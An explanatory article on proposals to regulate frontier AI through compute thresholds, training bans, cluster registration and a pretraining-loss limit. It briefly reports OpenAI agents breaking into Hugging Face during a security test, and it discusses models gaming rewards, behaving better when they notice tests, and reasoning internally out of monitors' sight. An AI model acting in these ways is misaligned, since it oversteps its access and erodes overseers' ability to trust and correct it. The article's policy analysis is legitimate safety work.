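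Anthropic has proposed since June that the compute threshold for large developers be lowered from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026, according to IT之家. He said Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. He argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone misses some very capable models, as Anthropic's own training figures suggest. He also said that because of this threshold, the rules did not cover a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

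The new threshold would match the EU's. But if efficiency triples each year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about two years of progress, and more than three have passed since the order. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, would still fall below the threshold. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

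### Thresholds that nobody may cross

Some proposals would forbid training above a certain limit. Setting that limit wrong does much more harm than setting a filter wrong, because a limit that is too low blocks useful models and one that is too high permits the system it was meant to prevent.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a size that costs around a million dollars. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limit is deliberately far below the compute used to train current leading models, which MIRI doesn't consider dangerous in the relevant sense. MIRI would rather limit abilities directly, but developers discover a model's abilities only after training, when the dangerous system may already exist.

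The draft would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and let inspectors monitor it. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an unregistered cluster couldn't realistically break the training limit. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links above 25 gigabits per second between machines, or work together on a task. The last condition covers training over slow links, which a bandwidth test alone would miss. Because better algorithms would steadily weaken the limit, the draft would also restrict some AI research.

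In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which a system runs at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. His training limit is a thousand times MIRI's, although both want to prevent superhuman AI that people can't control. The gap reflects the different safety margins they want and how little anyone knows about where the danger starts.

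The forum essay *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* tries to find a safe level of compute for a single machine. Its author is almost certain that a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, is safe, since it couldn't even store a normal human vocabulary with definitions. The author considers the ten fastest supercomputers almost certainly dangerous. The two levels are a factor of 2.4 trillion apart. Because people can connect machines that are each below the limit, the essay suggests setting the legal limit at least a thousand times below the level believed to be safe.

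The essay rates IBM's Watson, at 8×10¹³ FLOP/s, as probably dangerous, partly on the mistaken claim that it could have trained Google's LaMDA in under a year. Training LaMDA took about 3.6×10²³ FLOP, which would have taken Watson roughly 140 years. The essay uses the speed of only one of the 1,024 chips that Google used. An error of this size moves the proposed boundary a long way, and any attempt to derive a safe limit from so few examples is vulnerable to such errors.

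### A limit on prediction error

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed limits on pretraining loss and other measurements. In the OpenAI post that released the company's loss record, he asked developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would have to define that milestone concretely, and he gave the example of a successor to the current practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out. Further limits would follow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea of common limits, according to Zvi.

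Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit still works when training becomes more efficient. A developer that finds a method needing a third as much compute can train a better model without breaking a compute limit, but it will still reach a loss limit. A METR employee quoted by Zvi preferred loss for this reason, though he wasn't sure it was the right measure.

If loss kept falling at the rate METR calculated for 2026, OpenAI would get from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months. Pachocki expects new abilities in a range that starts at 0.70. Developers would have to agree on a limit, a common test and a milestone very quickly for the first limit to come before OpenAI reaches that range.

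According to IT之家, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected on 4 December that a loss limit would be easy to game. He cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are trying to meet it. A developer could, for example, leave text resembling the test out of pretraining, which would keep the measured loss high, and add it at a later stage that the limit didn't cover.

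Kaplan's other main objection was that developers who had to stop improving pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which a loss limit doesn't cover. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals its developers didn't intend. A loss limit set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed its more capable model, o3.

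The evidence that larger pretrained models are safer is weaker. In Anthropic's automated tests, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. But Kaplan cautioned that models have also become better at noticing tests, so some of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they notice one. He also conceded that stronger pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning internally, where monitors can't read it. This was one of Pachocki's reasons for wanting a limit.

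Kaplan would instead combine several checks on finished models and on the companies that build them. He suggests scoring models on ability tests such as the ECI, testing directly whether they can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, and placing outside auditors inside the companies. He also proposes that companies wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. Most of these checks require a trained model, so they can't replace a limit that applies before training. Pachocki had asked for limits based on loss "and other measurements", which could include many of Kaplan's checks.
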